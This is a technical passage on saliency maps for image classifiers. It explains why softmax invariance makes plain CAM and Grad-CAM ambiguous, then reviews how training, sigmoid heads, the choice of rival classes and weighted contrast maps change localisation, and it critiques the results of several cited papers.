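Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Probe* that two classifiers with the same predictions can have very different localisation scores. They constructed two linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the features of a frozen network, that made the same predictions and had the same loss. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain the class "bighorn" on a grid of images from different classes, and measured the share of positive relevance that fell inside the bighorn image. One probe scored 65.7 percent and the other 11.9 percent.

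### The same freedom in input gradients

Nothing in the argument requires feature maps. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, let $g(x)$ be any function of the image $x$ and add it to every logit. The gradient of each logit with respect to the pixels then changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything. The loss and its gradient do not change. For the correct class $i$, the loss gradient is

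$$-\nabla S_i + \sum_j P_j \nabla S_j$$

and its coefficients sum to −1 + 1 = 0, as the rule requires. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the gradient of a single logit is meaningless on its own.

Even so, the gradient of a single logit often does pick out the object in practice. One proposed explanation treats $e^{S_i(x)}$ as proportional to the joint probability of the image $x$ and the class $i$. The softmax keeps only the probability of each class given the image and discards the probability of the image itself. Adding the same function of $x$ to every logit changes only the discarded part. If this explanation is right, the gradient of the husky logit partly reflects what makes a picture typical of husky photographs, including whatever they share with wolf photographs.

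To test the idea, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. One version had an extra training term that made its implied image probabilities fit real images better, another had a term that made the fit worse, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least relevant and measured how much accuracy remained. The better-fitting and penalised versions kept the most accuracy, and the worse-fitting version kept the least. Gradients from the two best versions even ranked pixels by their relevance to the standard network better than its own gradients did.

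The results fit the hypothesis but do not settle it. The gradient penalty helped even though it does not target image probabilities, so smoother gradients might explain much of the improvement. The standard network also gave noisy images a higher implied probability than real ones, which a good model of what photographs look like should not do. And the experiment concerns pixel gradients, which are much noisier than class activation maps.

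Srinivas and Fleuret warn that adding a very fine ripple to the loss can change its gradient enormously, even though it changes the loss's value by no more than the ripple's height. Two networks that agree closely can therefore have very different gradients. This warning applies to immune maps as well, so a zero-sum contrast is safe only when the networks agree exactly.

### What training does to the shared weights

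A defender of plain maps can reply that training does not select weights by their predictions alone. The way a classifier is trained may also determine which weights it ends up with, among all those that give the same predictions.

The usual training loss for a softmax classifier is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For one image, its gradient with respect to the weight of class $c$ on channel $k$ is

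$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k^c} = (P_c - y_c)\,\bar F_k$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Summing over the classes gives

$$\sum_c \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k^c} = \Big(\sum_c P_c - \sum_c y_c\Big)\bar F_k = (1-1)\,\bar F_k = 0$$

For the example photograph, labelled "husky", the factors multiplying $\bar F_k$ are −0.270 for husky, 0.269 for wolf and 0.001 for car. A step of gradient descent raises the husky weight by exactly as much as it lowers the other two combined, so the sum of the class weights on each channel stays constant. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) proves this for stochastic gradient descent with or without momentum.

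The sum of the weights then keeps its starting value, which is usually small. If the starting weights are independent random numbers centred on zero, their average over $n$ classes is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ the size of a single weight, or 3 percent for 1,000 classes. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, reduces the sum further, and the loss does not restore it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, plain gradient descent halves the sum about every 69,000 steps.

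Lerma and Lucas argue that further training would not undo their change to VGG19, because the added term has no effect on the loss. This is true of their network, in which the factor of 10 is a fixed constant. If the factor were an ordinary trainable weight, it would still have no effect on the loss, but weight decay would shrink it toward zero.

### A plain map as a comparison with the average class

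When the class weights on every channel sum to zero, so do the class maps at every cell. With $n$ classes, the maps of the target's rivals must then add up to $-M_t$, and their average is

$$\bar M_{\text{rivals}} = -\frac{M_t}{n-1}$$

Subtracting this from the target's map gives

$$M_t - \bar M_{\text{rivals}} = M_t\Big(1 + \frac{1}{n-1}\Big) = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M_t$$

and therefore

$$M_t = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\big(M_t - \bar M_{\text{rivals}}\big)$$

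In a network with centred weights, meaning that they sum to zero across classes, the plain map for a class is already a contrast map between that class and the average of the other classes, up to a constant factor. For 1,000 classes, the plain map is 0.999 times the contrast map, and rescaling for display removes this difference.

If the weights are not centred, the plain map has one more term, the average of all the class maps:

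$$M_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c M_c + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\big(M_t - \bar M_{\text{rivals}}\big)$$

A common shift changes only this average, which we can call the common part. The rest depends on differences between classes.

The invented classifier is not centred, because its weights across the three classes sum to 3 for fur, 2 for the face mask and 1 for snow. Subtracting each channel's average weight from all three classes does not change the predictions, but it turns the husky map into (7.33, 4, −1.33, 0). This is two-thirds of (11, 6, −2, 0), the husky map minus the average of the wolf and car maps. The snow is now slightly negative, as it should be for a feature that counts only towards wolf. Anyone with access to the weights can centre them after training with very little computation, and the result does not depend on how large the original common part was.

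Centring settles which map to draw, but it provides only a weak comparison. The body is still 55 percent as bright as the face, because the average rival is half car. In ImageNet, a wolf would be one of 999 rivals, alongside buses, mushrooms and musical instruments. The reply from training can therefore justify a plain map as an answer to "why husky and not the average class?", but it does little to answer "why not wolf?"

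The same reasoning applies to Grad-CAM in networks with more complicated layers below the last one. If the final layer's weights sum to zero across classes, the logits of any image add up to the sum of the biases. This sum is constant, so its gradient is zero, and the Grad-CAM maps of all the classes, taken before ReLU, sum to zero at any layer.

An easy check is to add up the logits for each of several images and see whether the total varies between images. In the altered VGG19, the total would vary strongly with the contents of the top-left corner. Subtracting the average logit from the target's logit before computing the gradients would remove the planted term completely.

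### How large the common part gets

Theory gives some reason to expect centred weights late in training. *Imbalance Trouble* (2022) shows that the class weights sum to zero in an idealised arrangement of class weights and features for datasets with unequal numbers of images per class. But some popular optimisers do not preserve the sum of the class weights during training.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. On the first step, every weight therefore moves by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. Taking the learning rate as one unit, the husky photograph would raise the husky weight on fur by one and lower the wolf and car weights by one each. These steps sum to −1, even though the gradients sum to zero.

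Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the effect in language models, whose last layer has a weight vector for each of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They divided the length of the mean vector by the average length of the individual vectors. In models of 125 to 760 million parameters trained with Adam, the ratio was between 0.63 and 0.82. They then changed the optimiser so that all tokens shared one step-size correction, and the ratio fell to between 0.01 and 0.03.

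These figures show that the common part can be large, but they probably overstate the problem for image classifiers. In language models, some tokens are thousands of times more frequent than others, and Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trace the drift to this imbalance, since Adam takes relatively larger steps for rare tokens. ImageNet, however, has roughly equal numbers of images per class. Computing the ratio for any classifier with a linear last layer takes a few lines of code, and the result would be more informative about that network than the theory or the language-model figures.

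Rounding can also break the zero sum. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Grokking or Glitching?* when they trained networks for a very long time without weight decay. Once the correct class's logit leads all the others by about 16, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the correct class's gradient to exactly zero. The wrong classes' gradients are tiny but nonzero, so the sum is no longer zero and the average class weight starts to drift away from the average feature. The features then drift the opposite way, and each drift accelerates the other.

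The networks kept classifying their training images perfectly while even the correct classes' logits became very negative. In a network with average pooling, the plain map of a correct class would then be mostly negative, and ReLU would set most of it to zero.

The drift eventually caused sudden jumps in the loss. Liu and colleagues saw these jumps in all 20 of their CIFAR-10 runs with four kinds of network, but not with an 18-layer ResNet. Computing the loss in 64-bit arithmetic prevented the jumps. Most of these experiments used the whole training set at every step. With ordinary batches of 256 images, a VGG network showed no jumps, but its logits still grew rapidly late in training, and subtracting the average class weight slowed this growth considerably. This is an extreme case, since few people train image classifiers for a million steps without weight decay, but it shows that predictions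 can be accurate even when the common part is much larger than everything else.

### Training a separate sigmoid head

Oh and Noh instead replace the softmax comparison. To build their sigmoid branch, they copy the classification layers of a trained network, reinitialize the copy's weights and train it with one sigmoid per class, keeping the original network frozen.

A sigmoid does not cancel common shifts, so its output fixes the level of each logit. If the three logits of the invented classifier fed separate sigmoids, adding 3 to the snow weights would raise the "car" output from 0.182 to 0.818 for a photograph of a husky. This would greatly increase the loss, so training would push the weights back.

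The new branch still makes a comparison, now between the presence of a class and its absence. Its husky output learns to distinguish husky photographs from photographs of every other class. Fur would probably keep a positive weight, since most things in a large dataset have no fur, and the map would again highlight the husky's body.

The balance between positive and negative examples also matters. In ImageNet, 999 images lack a given class for every one that contains it, so Oh and Noh give the positive examples 999 times the weight. Without this weighting, Grad-CAM on VGG-16 correctly labelled and located only 9.28 percent of objects, compared with 44.68 percent with it.

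They tested the maps on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species, and Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models. Their main measure multiplies the image by the map, so that dim regions fade to black, and records how far the predicted class's probability falls. These are the average drops in percent with the original softmax weights and with the sigmoid branch, where lower is better:

| Network | Method | CUB-200, softmax | CUB-200, sigmoid | Cars, softmax | Cars, sigmoid |
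|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CAM | 45.36 | 37.20 | 31.45 | 43.58 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 38.88 | 35.66 | 56.10 | 9.96 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM++ | 31.11 | 33.98 | 39.63 | 9.46 |
| VGG-16 | XGrad-CAM | 38.56 | 38.04 | 50.59 | 9.69 |
| VGG-16 | LayerCAM | 37.19 | 41.58 | 47.51 | 10.51 |
| ResNet-50 | CAM | 44.17 | 13.86 | 48.86 | 3.77 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 46.38 | 19.07 | 29.53 | 3.66 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM++ | 43.15 | 18.88 | 24.68 | 3.65 |
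| ResNet-50 | XGrad-CAM | 46.38 | 19.07 | 29.53 | 3.66 |
| ResNet-50 | LayerCAM | 43.69 | 19.07 | 22.64 | 3.66 |

The sigmoid branch did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons, often by a wide margin. Oh and Noh describe the exceptions as minor but don't mention the largest one, plain CAM with VGG-16 on Stanford Cars, where the drop worsened by 12 points. A second measure, the share of images for which masking raised the network's confidence, improved in 18 of 20.

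The change of comparison may not account for all of this. A map that is bright everywhere leaves the image intact and scores a drop of zero, so a broader map can score better without being more faithful. Oh and Noh report that their maps do spread over more of the object. ResNet-50 ends in average pooling and a linear layer, so CAM and Grad-CAM should differ only by a constant factor, yet their drops on Stanford Cars in the softmax columns are 48.86 and 29.53. Some difference in the trained networks or in the display must account for those 19 points, and it could affect the other comparisons too.

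Localisation on ImageNet changed less consistently. With plain CAM, the share of objects that the network both labelled and located correctly rose from 47.69 to 49.44 percent for ResNet-50 and from 42.16 to 44.11 percent for InceptionV3, but barely changed for VGG-16. With Grad-CAM, it rose from 37.04 to 44.68 percent for VGG-16 but fell by just under one point for each of the other two networks.

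Much of the gain depends on a further step, in which Oh and Noh set all negative channel weights to zero before drawing the map. Without it, plain CAM on ResNet-50 scored only 39.82 percent, well below the ordinary softmax map. The method is meant to restore the signs of the weights, so its reliance on discarding the negative ones is awkward. Oh and Noh do not try the same step on the softmax weights, so their results do not show how much of the improvement it could have produced alone.

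Gairola and colleagues compared the two kinds of training more broadly, using probes on frozen networks, and found that the outcome depended on the explanation method. For layer-wise relevance propagation, sigmoid training raised the localisation score from 52 to 92 percent on one ResNet-50 and from 19 to 51 percent on another. Grad-CAM improved consistently only on B-cos networks, which are designed to encourage weights to align with their inputs. So for class activation maps on ordinary networks, the case for a sigmoid head is much less certain than it would seem from the shift argument alone.

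## How the rival classes in training change the map

Retraining a network against different classes can change a map more than a common shift can, because retraining produces new feature maps as well as new weights. Meng and colleagues tested this by keeping the target class fixed and changing the class the network had to distinguish it from.

One experiment used photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset of everyday scenes with 20 labelled classes, such as aeroplane and TV monitor. A two-class version of ResNet-152 was trained for every pair of classes, and Grad-CAM maps were drawn for both classes in each pair, giving 380 combinations of target and rival. Maps were also drawn from one network trained on all 20 classes.

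The dataset includes hand-drawn outlines of the objects, so they could score each map. They turned the map into a mask by keeping the pixels with a brightness above 0.15, then measured the mask's intersection over union (IoU) with the true outline:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|\text{mask} \cap \text{object}|}{|\text{mask} \cup \text{object}|}$$

A mask that matches the object exactly scores 100 percent. A mask scores 50 percent if it covers only half the object, and also if it covers the whole object plus an equal area of background. The mean IoU over a set of images or classes is the mIoU. These are some of the scores for "cat":

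| Rivals in training | mIoU for cat, percent |
|---|---|
| Chair | 54.1 |
| TV monitor | 53.8 |
| Person | 50.8 |
| Dog | 45.2 |
| Horse | 37.5 |
| Cow | 37.2 |
| All 19 other classes | 44.9 |

Meng and colleagues suggest that having many rival classes is itself a problem, because only a small part of the object distinguishes the target from all of them. But the choice of rivals must matter as well as the number, because the 20-class network also has to tell cats from cows, yet its maps scored higher than those of the network whose only rival class was cows.

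### Shared parts and shared backgrounds

Two mechanisms could explain the differences, although Meng and colleagues tested neither. If a rival has the same parts as the target, those parts do not help to tell the two apart, so the network gives them little weight and they fade from the map, which then covers less of the object. If a rival appears in the same surroundings as the target, the background fades for the same reason, and the map fits the object better.

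We can use the invented classifier to see how each rival class would affect the score. Suppose we train three two-class networks for "husky". For simplicity, we assume the feature maps don't change. The husky occupies the face and body cells.

| Rival in training | Fur weight | Face-mask weight | Snow weight | Husky map | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | (4, 0, −2, 0) | 1/2 |
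| Car, always on dry roads | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | (7, 6, 2, 0) | 2/3 |
| Car, in snow as often as huskies | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | (7, 6, 0, 0) | 1 |

If a classifier is trained to tell huskies from wolves, fur doesn't help because both animals have it, so the map leaves out the body. If the huskies are photographed in snow and the rival class is cars on dry roads, the map includes the body but also the snow, since both distinguish huskies from cars. If the cars are in snow too, the map includes only the animal. By this reasoning, the best rival class for outlining an object would look nothing like it but appear in the same places.

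The scores that Meng and colleagues report give some support to both mechanisms when averaged over groups of rival classes. In the table below, the vehicles are aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bus, car, motorbike and train, and the household objects are bottle, chair, dining table, potted plant, sofa and TV monitor.

| Target | Other four-legged animals | Vehicles | Household objects | 20-class network |
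|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 39.8 | 46.7 | 50.6 | 44.9 |
| Dog | 39.2 | 44.5 | 44.9 | 40.5 |
| Cow | 35.8 | 41.4 | 36.2 | 37.8 |
| Horse | 36.8 | 41.7 | 38.1 | 30.5 |
| Sheep | 32.7 | 34.9 | 32.7 | 27.3 |

Vehicles were better rivals than other four-legged animals for all five targets, as expected if shared legs, fur and heads drop out of the map. Household objects were the best rivals for cats and, by a very small margin, for dogs, both of which people often photograph indoors. Vehicles did better than household objects for cows, horses and sheep. The TV monitor fits the same pattern, with its best score against sofa (39.9) and its worst against aeroplane (15.4).

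This grouping was made after seeing the results, and many individual pairs do not fit it. Buses share wheels, windows and streets with cars, yet "bus" scored best against "car", at 55.4. Its score against "aeroplane" was almost the same, but it fell to 42.5 against "train" and 40.8 against "sofa". "Motorbike" scored best against "bottle" (51.8) and "sofa" (49.9), which share neither its parts nor its surroundings, and "boat" scored best against "sheep". A rule such as "choose an unlike class" or "choose a look-alike" would often fail. When a rival shares both parts and surroundings with the target, the two mechanisms also push the score in opposite directions, and the argument gives no way to predict which effect will be larger.

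Some of the variation may be noise, since Meng and colleagues report one score per pair and do not show how much it would change with retraining. Training length may also contribute. They stopped training each two-class network once its accuracy passed 95 percent or it had gone through the data more than ten times. Cats and chairs are presumably easier to separate than cats and dogs, so the cat-chair network may have stopped sooner and stayed closer to the ImageNet-trained network that they all started from.

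### Experiments on each mechanism

A test of shared parts is cleaner when the experimenter chooses what the classes share. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects into photographs of ten kinds of scene. In one experiment, they pasted a dog into every picture of a bamboo forest. They made ten versions of the training set, with dogs in one scene class, two, and so on up to all ten, and trained a scene classifier on each.

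When dogs appeared in one to six of the ten classes, removing the dog from the test pictures lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points. When they appeared in seven or more, removing the dog changed accuracy by two points at most. The classifier therefore relied on the dog to recognize bamboo forests only when enough of the rival classes had no dogs. The results cover a single scene class, and the change looks more like a step than a gradual decline. They are also about accuracy, so they apply to the maps only if the maps faithfully show what the classifier relies on.

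Yang and Kim also trained two networks on identical images, one to classify the objects and the other to classify the scenes. Every object appeared in every kind of scene. The choice of classes alone determined which part of the picture each network used. Removing the objects reduced the object classifier's accuracy from 91.1 to 9.7 percent, about what guessing would give, while the scene classifier's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0 to 95.5 percent.

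*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) explains why a map can fail to separate an object from its background even when the classifier is perfect. Suppose water is a stronger sign of "duck" than a duck's feet are, because most duck photographs show water and few show feet. A map that ranks regions by how strongly they indicate the class will rank the water above the feet, so no brightness threshold can keep the feet without also keeping the water. The paper recommends adding photographs of water without ducks, which amounts to giving the network a rival class with the same background.

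Two groups have tried adding rival classes in training. Kamalzare, Kahani and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of scene context on weakly supervised semantic segmentation*, added scenes such as sea and railway track to the training data as separate classes. They chose scenes that often accompany one object and rarely the others, and removed any pictures that contained the object. Compared with the same method without the scenes, the score for "boat" rose by up to 26 points and the score for "train" by up to 20. Earlier work had added more photographs of the object classes, which did little for boats and trains, so the gains seem to have come from the rival scenes and not the amount of data. The scores are for the final segmentation network, which labels every pixel and learns partly from CAMs, so they measure the effect on the maps only indirectly.

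Lee, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation using Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured the maps themselves. They collected 5,190 photographs that contained none of the 20 PASCAL VOC objects but in which a classifier wrongly detected one, such as railway tracks that it labelled "train". Training the network to predict none of the 20 classes for these photographs raised the mIoU only from 49.5 to 50.0. It reached 53.3 when they added a loss term that pushed the features of object photographs away from those of the misleading backgrounds. The full method most improved the results for trains, aeroplanes, boats, birds and horses, which all tend to appear in characteristic settings. Shared backgrounds therefore do influence the map, but training with a rival class that has the same background may not be enough to remove that influence.

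### Merging look-alike classes

An alternative to choosing a rival that looks different is to merge similar-looking classes so that they are no longer rivals. In *On Label Granularity and Object Localization*, Cole, Wilber and colleagues (2022) trained networks on the same 138,000 animal photographs with labels at six levels of biological classification. Species labels require the network to separate closely related animals, while order labels put cats, dogs and bears in one class.

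| Label level | Species | Genus | Family | Order | Taxonomic class | Phylum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 500 | 317 | 184 | 61 | 18 | 5 |
| CAM localisation score | 60.2 | 62.7 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 65.2 | 60.3 |

The score is the percentage of images in which a box drawn around the bright region overlaps the true box by at least a set threshold, averaged over three thresholds. The gain of 5.2 points from species to order is much larger than the variation from retraining, which had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.8 points. It also exceeds the gain from any of the more elaborate localisation methods tested with species labels, the best of which scored 60.7. Coarser labels also helped with bird species and aircraft models, but not with ImageNet, whose label hierarchy does not group classes consistently by how specific they are.

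Cole and colleagues found that the predicted boxes were typically larger than the animals when the network was trained with species labels, and that coarser labels shrank them closer to the true size. This counts against the idea that merging similar species improves the maps by letting their shared parts back in, because the maps would then have grown. The share of brightness inside the true box also rose with coarser labels, until it collapsed at the level of phylum. There the maps broke into many pieces, and Cole and colleagues suspect that the network was relying on broad features of the scene, such as land or water.

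Neither mechanism predicts all of this. One possibility is that an order contains animals from many habitats, which makes any single background a poor clue, whereas a phylum is so broad that habitat becomes useful again. The number of photographs per label cannot be the main reason, because training with only 50 photographs for each of the 184 families matched the result of training with species labels on the full dataset.

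Cole and colleagues averaged the species-trained network's maps across all the species in each genus, family or larger group, but this did not work as a substitute for training on those groups. The score fell at each broader level, to 55.0 for orders and 40.1 for phyla. The benefit came from what the network learned when it no longer had to separate the species.

*Class Activation Map generation by Multiple Level Class Grouping and Orthogonal Constraint* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2019) shows an example in which merging similar classes enlarges the map. The ordinary 20-class network highlighted only a cat's head. A network trained on eight groups of similar classes, one of which combined cats and dogs, highlighted the head and the body. The shared-parts account predicts this, but the effect across the whole dataset was modest. Combining maps from networks with 20, 12, 8 and 5 groups raised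 the mIoU on the validation images from 23.6 to 25.0 with a 50-layer ResNet. Part of this gain could come from averaging several networks, whatever their classes.

### Choosing the rivals automatically

Meng and colleagues wanted to use rival classes to make better maps, and their most striking results overstate how well this works. Averaging the maps from the three best rivals for each target gave an mIoU of 40.1, against 27.2 for the 20-class network. But they chose the best rivals by comparing each map with the true outlines, which aren't available to someone who needs the map to find an object. Picking the highest of 19 scores would also inflate the result even if the rivals differed only by chance.

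Their practical method chooses rivals from the mistakes of a classifier. They trained a network on all 20 classes and defined the similarity of class $i$ to class $j$ as

$$B_{ij} = \sum_k v_{ik}(j)$$

where $v_{ik}(j)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$ for the $k$-th photograph of class $i$. They then sorted the classes into four groups, starting at random and repeatedly moving each class to the group it resembled most on average. In the main version of the method, the target's rivals are the most similar class from each group. A separate two-class network learns each comparison, and the final map is the average of the four.

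A weakness of this measure of similarity is that it mixes resemblance with shared surroundings, and the two should have opposite effects on how well a map fits the object. One of the groups contains cat, dog, chair, sofa and TV monitor, and another contains aeroplane, bird, cow and sheep. A cat does not look like a sofa, but the two often appear in the same room, so a classifier that has learned to recognise the room may confuse them.

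Meng and colleagues also changed how they drew the maps. Besides the last layer, they used several earlier ones, which preserve finer detail, and combined the results into a multi-layer map. The table gives the mIoU on the validation images with and without this step:

| Network | 20-class Grad-CAM | Random rivals | Selected rivals | Random rivals, multi-layer | Selected rivals, multi-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
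| ResNet-50 | 25.49 | 27.06 | 27.19 | 28.77 | 28.40 |
| ResNet-101 | 27.94 | 26.38 | 27.25 | 32.68 | 33.43 |
| ResNet-152 | 27.24 | 25.72 | 26.60 | 33.56 | 34.66 |
| VGG-19 | 22.43 | 32.02 | 33.54 | 34.54 | 34.62 |
| ResNet-18 | 19.65 | 24.57 | 24.53 | 30.83 | 29.55 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 25.54 | 26.07 | 25.19 | 23.03 | 22.74 |

On ResNet-101, selecting the rivals without the multi-layer step gave slightly worse maps than the ordinary 20-class network. The large gain, to 33.43, came only with multi-layer maps, and most of it also appeared with random rivals. Across the table, selected rivals beat random ones in seven of twelve comparisons, with differences between −1.3 and +1.5 points, so the method of selection evidently contributes little.

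Two-class training alone helped on some networks. On VGG-19, random rivals raised the score by almost ten points without any change to the layers. However, the comparison is unfair because the 20-class network went through the data 200 times, while the two-class networks stopped early. Meng and colleagues also report no multi-layer maps for the 20-class network and no average over several 20-class networks. Without these, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from having fewer rivals.

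Two of the paper's results are also hard to reconcile. With ResNet-152, averaging the maps from all 19 rivals scored 35.2, but averaging the maps from a few random rivals scored only 25.7, although the baseline was 27.2 in both cases. The random rivals reached 33.6 with multi-layer maps, so perhaps the scores for individual pairs also came from multi-layer maps, even though the paper describes them as ordinary Grad-CAM. If so, the 54.1 for cat against chair can't be compared with the 20-class network's 44.9, though comparisons between rivals would still be valid.

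### Why a better outline may be a worse explanation

Even a perfect version of this method would not explain the 20-class network. The cat-and-chair network has its own weights and feature maps, and its map shows what that network used to separate cats from chairs. If the 20-class network labels a photograph "cat" because of the ears, but the cat-and-chair network's map covers the whole animal, that map does not show why the 20-class network chose "cat". To explain the 20-class network, one has to compare the target with a chosen rival without retraining.

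The outline score is also a poor measure for this purpose, because an incorrect map can score higher than a correct one. In the invented example, the map for the network trained on huskies and wolves highlights only the face and scores one half. That map is correct, since only the face separates the two classes. A map that also covered the body would score higher, but it would misrepresent the network.

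The mIoU for "dining table" dropped sharply when Lee and colleagues trained their network on misleading backgrounds, but they think the maps may have become more accurate. Many of the official outlines for tables wrongly include the plates, cutlery and food on top. A network that has seen plates without tables may learn to leave them out of the table's map, which lowers the mIoU.

### Changing the loss instead of the classes

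The list of classes determines which rival classes a network is trained on, and the loss determines how strongly they compete. *Class Re-Activation Maps for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies the effect of the loss in a segmentation pipeline. A classifier learns from whole-image labels, its CAMs are turned into rough masks, and a second network learns from the masks to label every pixel. The classifier usually has a separate sigmoid and loss for each class, because one photograph can contain several objects.

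They compared this per-class loss with the softmax loss on photographs from the MS COCO dataset that contain only one labelled class. With all 80 classes, the two networks classified equally well, but the softmax network's CAMs matched the outlines better. The difference was especially large when they trained on only five hoofed animals, including horses and cows.

Their explanation is based on the gradients. If a network with only the classes "cow" and "horse" gives both a logit of 10 for a photograph of a cow, the per-class loss pushes the horse logit down with a strength of about 0.5 and leaves the cow logit almost alone, because a sigmoid of 10 is already close to 1. If both logits are −10, it pushes the cow logit up and hardly affects the horse logit. The softmax loss depends only on the difference between the logits, so in both cases it pushes the cow logit up and the horse logit down,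 each with a strength of 0.5. This continues until the network has found features that separate the two classes.

This result seems to conflict with the shared-parts mechanism. If competition between similar classes removes their common features from the map, stronger competition among hoofed animals should have made the maps cover less of each animal and score worse. Chen and colleagues argue instead that stronger competition makes the network learn more features specific to each class, which fills in missing parts of the object. The hoofed-animal comparison is confounded because the network with the per-class loss also classified images less accurately. The 80-class comparison doesn't have this confound, so it still provides some evidence against the mechanism.

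Softmax alone does not suit photographs with several objects, because raising the probability of one class lowers that of the others, even when all of them are present. On PASCAL VOC, replacing the per-class loss with softmax lowered the mIoU of the CAMs from 48.8 to 44.6. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the per-class loss and added a softmax loss at a later stage. They compute the CAM of each class present in the photograph and multiply the feature maps by it, which produces one set of features per class. A second linear layer then classifies each set, under a softmax loss that also updates the rest of the network.

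The resulting maps, called ReCAM, scored 54.8 on PASCAL VOC when computed with the weights of the two linear layers multiplied together. The original layer's weights alone gave 52.1, so the added competition had improved the maps even without the new layer's weights. On MS COCO the gain was smaller, from 33.1 to 34.6. The benefit also shrank when other methods had already cleaned up the masks. With one common refinement, the final segmentation score on PASCAL VOC rose from 63.5 to 68.7, but with the strongest combination tested it rose only from 68.1 to 68.4.

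On a masking test, however, Oh and Noh got better maps from separate sigmoids, so neither loss is better for every purpose.

Later work on medical images has changed both the classes and the competition between them. *WeakMedSAM* (2025) addresses two-class problems, such as separating scans with and without tumours, where other structures regularly appear alongside the target. It splits each class into sub-classes and trains the network to recognise these as an additional task, while a separate output still chooses between the original two classes. The sub-class output is meant to capture the variation within each class, so that the main output depends more on the features that distinguish tumour from no tumour. Splitting classes is the opposite of merging species into orders, although here the sub-classes are added to the original comparison and do not replace it.

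*Mutually Exclusive Multiclass Lesion Segmentation in Neuroimaging* (2026) describes ReCAM as a way of introducing competition between classes, and says such refinements improve localisation. It describes two problems as unsolved when a brain scan may show several kinds of lesion. Common kinds dominate training because others are much rarer, and different kinds can overlap in structure.

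## Explaining the probability: a comparison with all rivals at once

Retraining against a chosen rival produces a new network, so the resulting map can't show why the original network scored husky above wolf. The original network's softmax probability for the target depends on the scores of all the rival classes, so a map computed from that probability compares the target with all of them. Wang and Wang prove that, up to a constant factor, this map equals the target's plain map minus a weighted average of the rivals' plain maps. The weights come from the network's output for that image, and rivals with higher probabilities count for more.

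### The gradient of the probability

The derivation is easiest from the logarithm of the softmax formula. For the target class $t$,

$$\ln P_t = S_t - \ln \sum_j e^{S_j}$$

The target's logit appears both on its own and inside the sum, so raising it slightly changes $\ln P_t$ at the rate $1 - P_t$. Raising a rival's logit changes it at the rate $-P_j$. A small change in $P_t$ is $P_t$ times the change in its logarithm, which gives

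$$\frac{\partial P_t}{\partial S_t} = P_t(1-P_t), \qquad \frac{\partial P_t}{\partial S_j} = -P_t P_j \quad (j \neq t)$$

In the invented classifier, the derivative of the husky probability is 0.197 with respect to the husky logit, −0.196 with respect to the wolf logit and −0.001 with respect to the car logit.

Grad-CAM needs the rate at which $P_t$ changes with a cell of a feature map. That cell affects every logit, so the chain rule adds up all the routes:

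$$\frac{\partial P_t}{\partial F_k(x,y)} = P_t(1-P_t)\frac{\partial S_t}{\partial F_k(x,y)} - P_t\sum_{j \neq t} P_j \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial F_k(x,y)}$$

The rivals' probabilities add up to $1 - P_t$. Dividing each of them by this total gives the rival's share of the remaining probability:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{P_j}{1-P_t} = \frac{e^{S_j}}{\sum_{i \neq t} e^{S_i}}$$

Grad-CAM then averages the gradients and adds up the weighted feature maps. Both steps are linear, so the maps combine in the same way as the gradients:

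$$M_t^{\text{prob}} = P_t(1-P_t)\Big(M_t - \sum_{j \neq t}\alpha_j M_j\Big)$$

The factor in front is the same for every cell and affects only the overall brightness. Cai derives the same map in the form $P_t \sum_{j \neq t} P_j (M_t - M_j)$ and shows that the result also holds for HiResCAM. The result holds only before ReLU, because setting the negative cells in two maps to zero and then subtracting the maps gives a different answer from subtracting first. Wang and Wang omit ReLU because they read the negative cells as evidence for the rivals.

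Nobody has to draw a separate map for each class. One backward pass from the probability does the whole subtraction.

### Mean, max and weighted contrast

Earlier methods had already subtracted the rivals' maps, but with other weights. Mean contrast gives every rival the same weight, $1/(n-1)$ for $n$ classes. Max contrast subtracts only the map of the highest-scoring rival. Wang and Wang use the shares $\alpha_j$ and call the result weighted contrast. For the husky photograph, wolf has 99.6 percent of the remaining probability and car 0.4 percent, which leads to these maps:

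| Target | Plain | Mean contrast | Max contrast | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | (12, 8, 0, 0) | (11, 6, −2, 0) | (8, 0, −4, 0) | (8.0, 0.05, −4.0, 0) |
| Wolf | (4, 8, 4, 0) | (−1, 6, 4, 0) | (−8, 0, 4, 0) | (−8.0, 0.02, 4.0, 0) |
| Car | (−2, −4, 0, 0) | (−10, −12, −2, 0) | (−14, −12, 0, 0) | (−11.8, −12.0, −1.1, 0) |

Mean contrast leaves the husky's body at 6, because half of the comparison is with a car. With 200 bird species, Wang and Wang found the mean-contrast map almost indistinguishable from the plain map, as expected if the class weights are nearly centred. Max and weighted contrast both remove the body, which supports husky and wolf equally.

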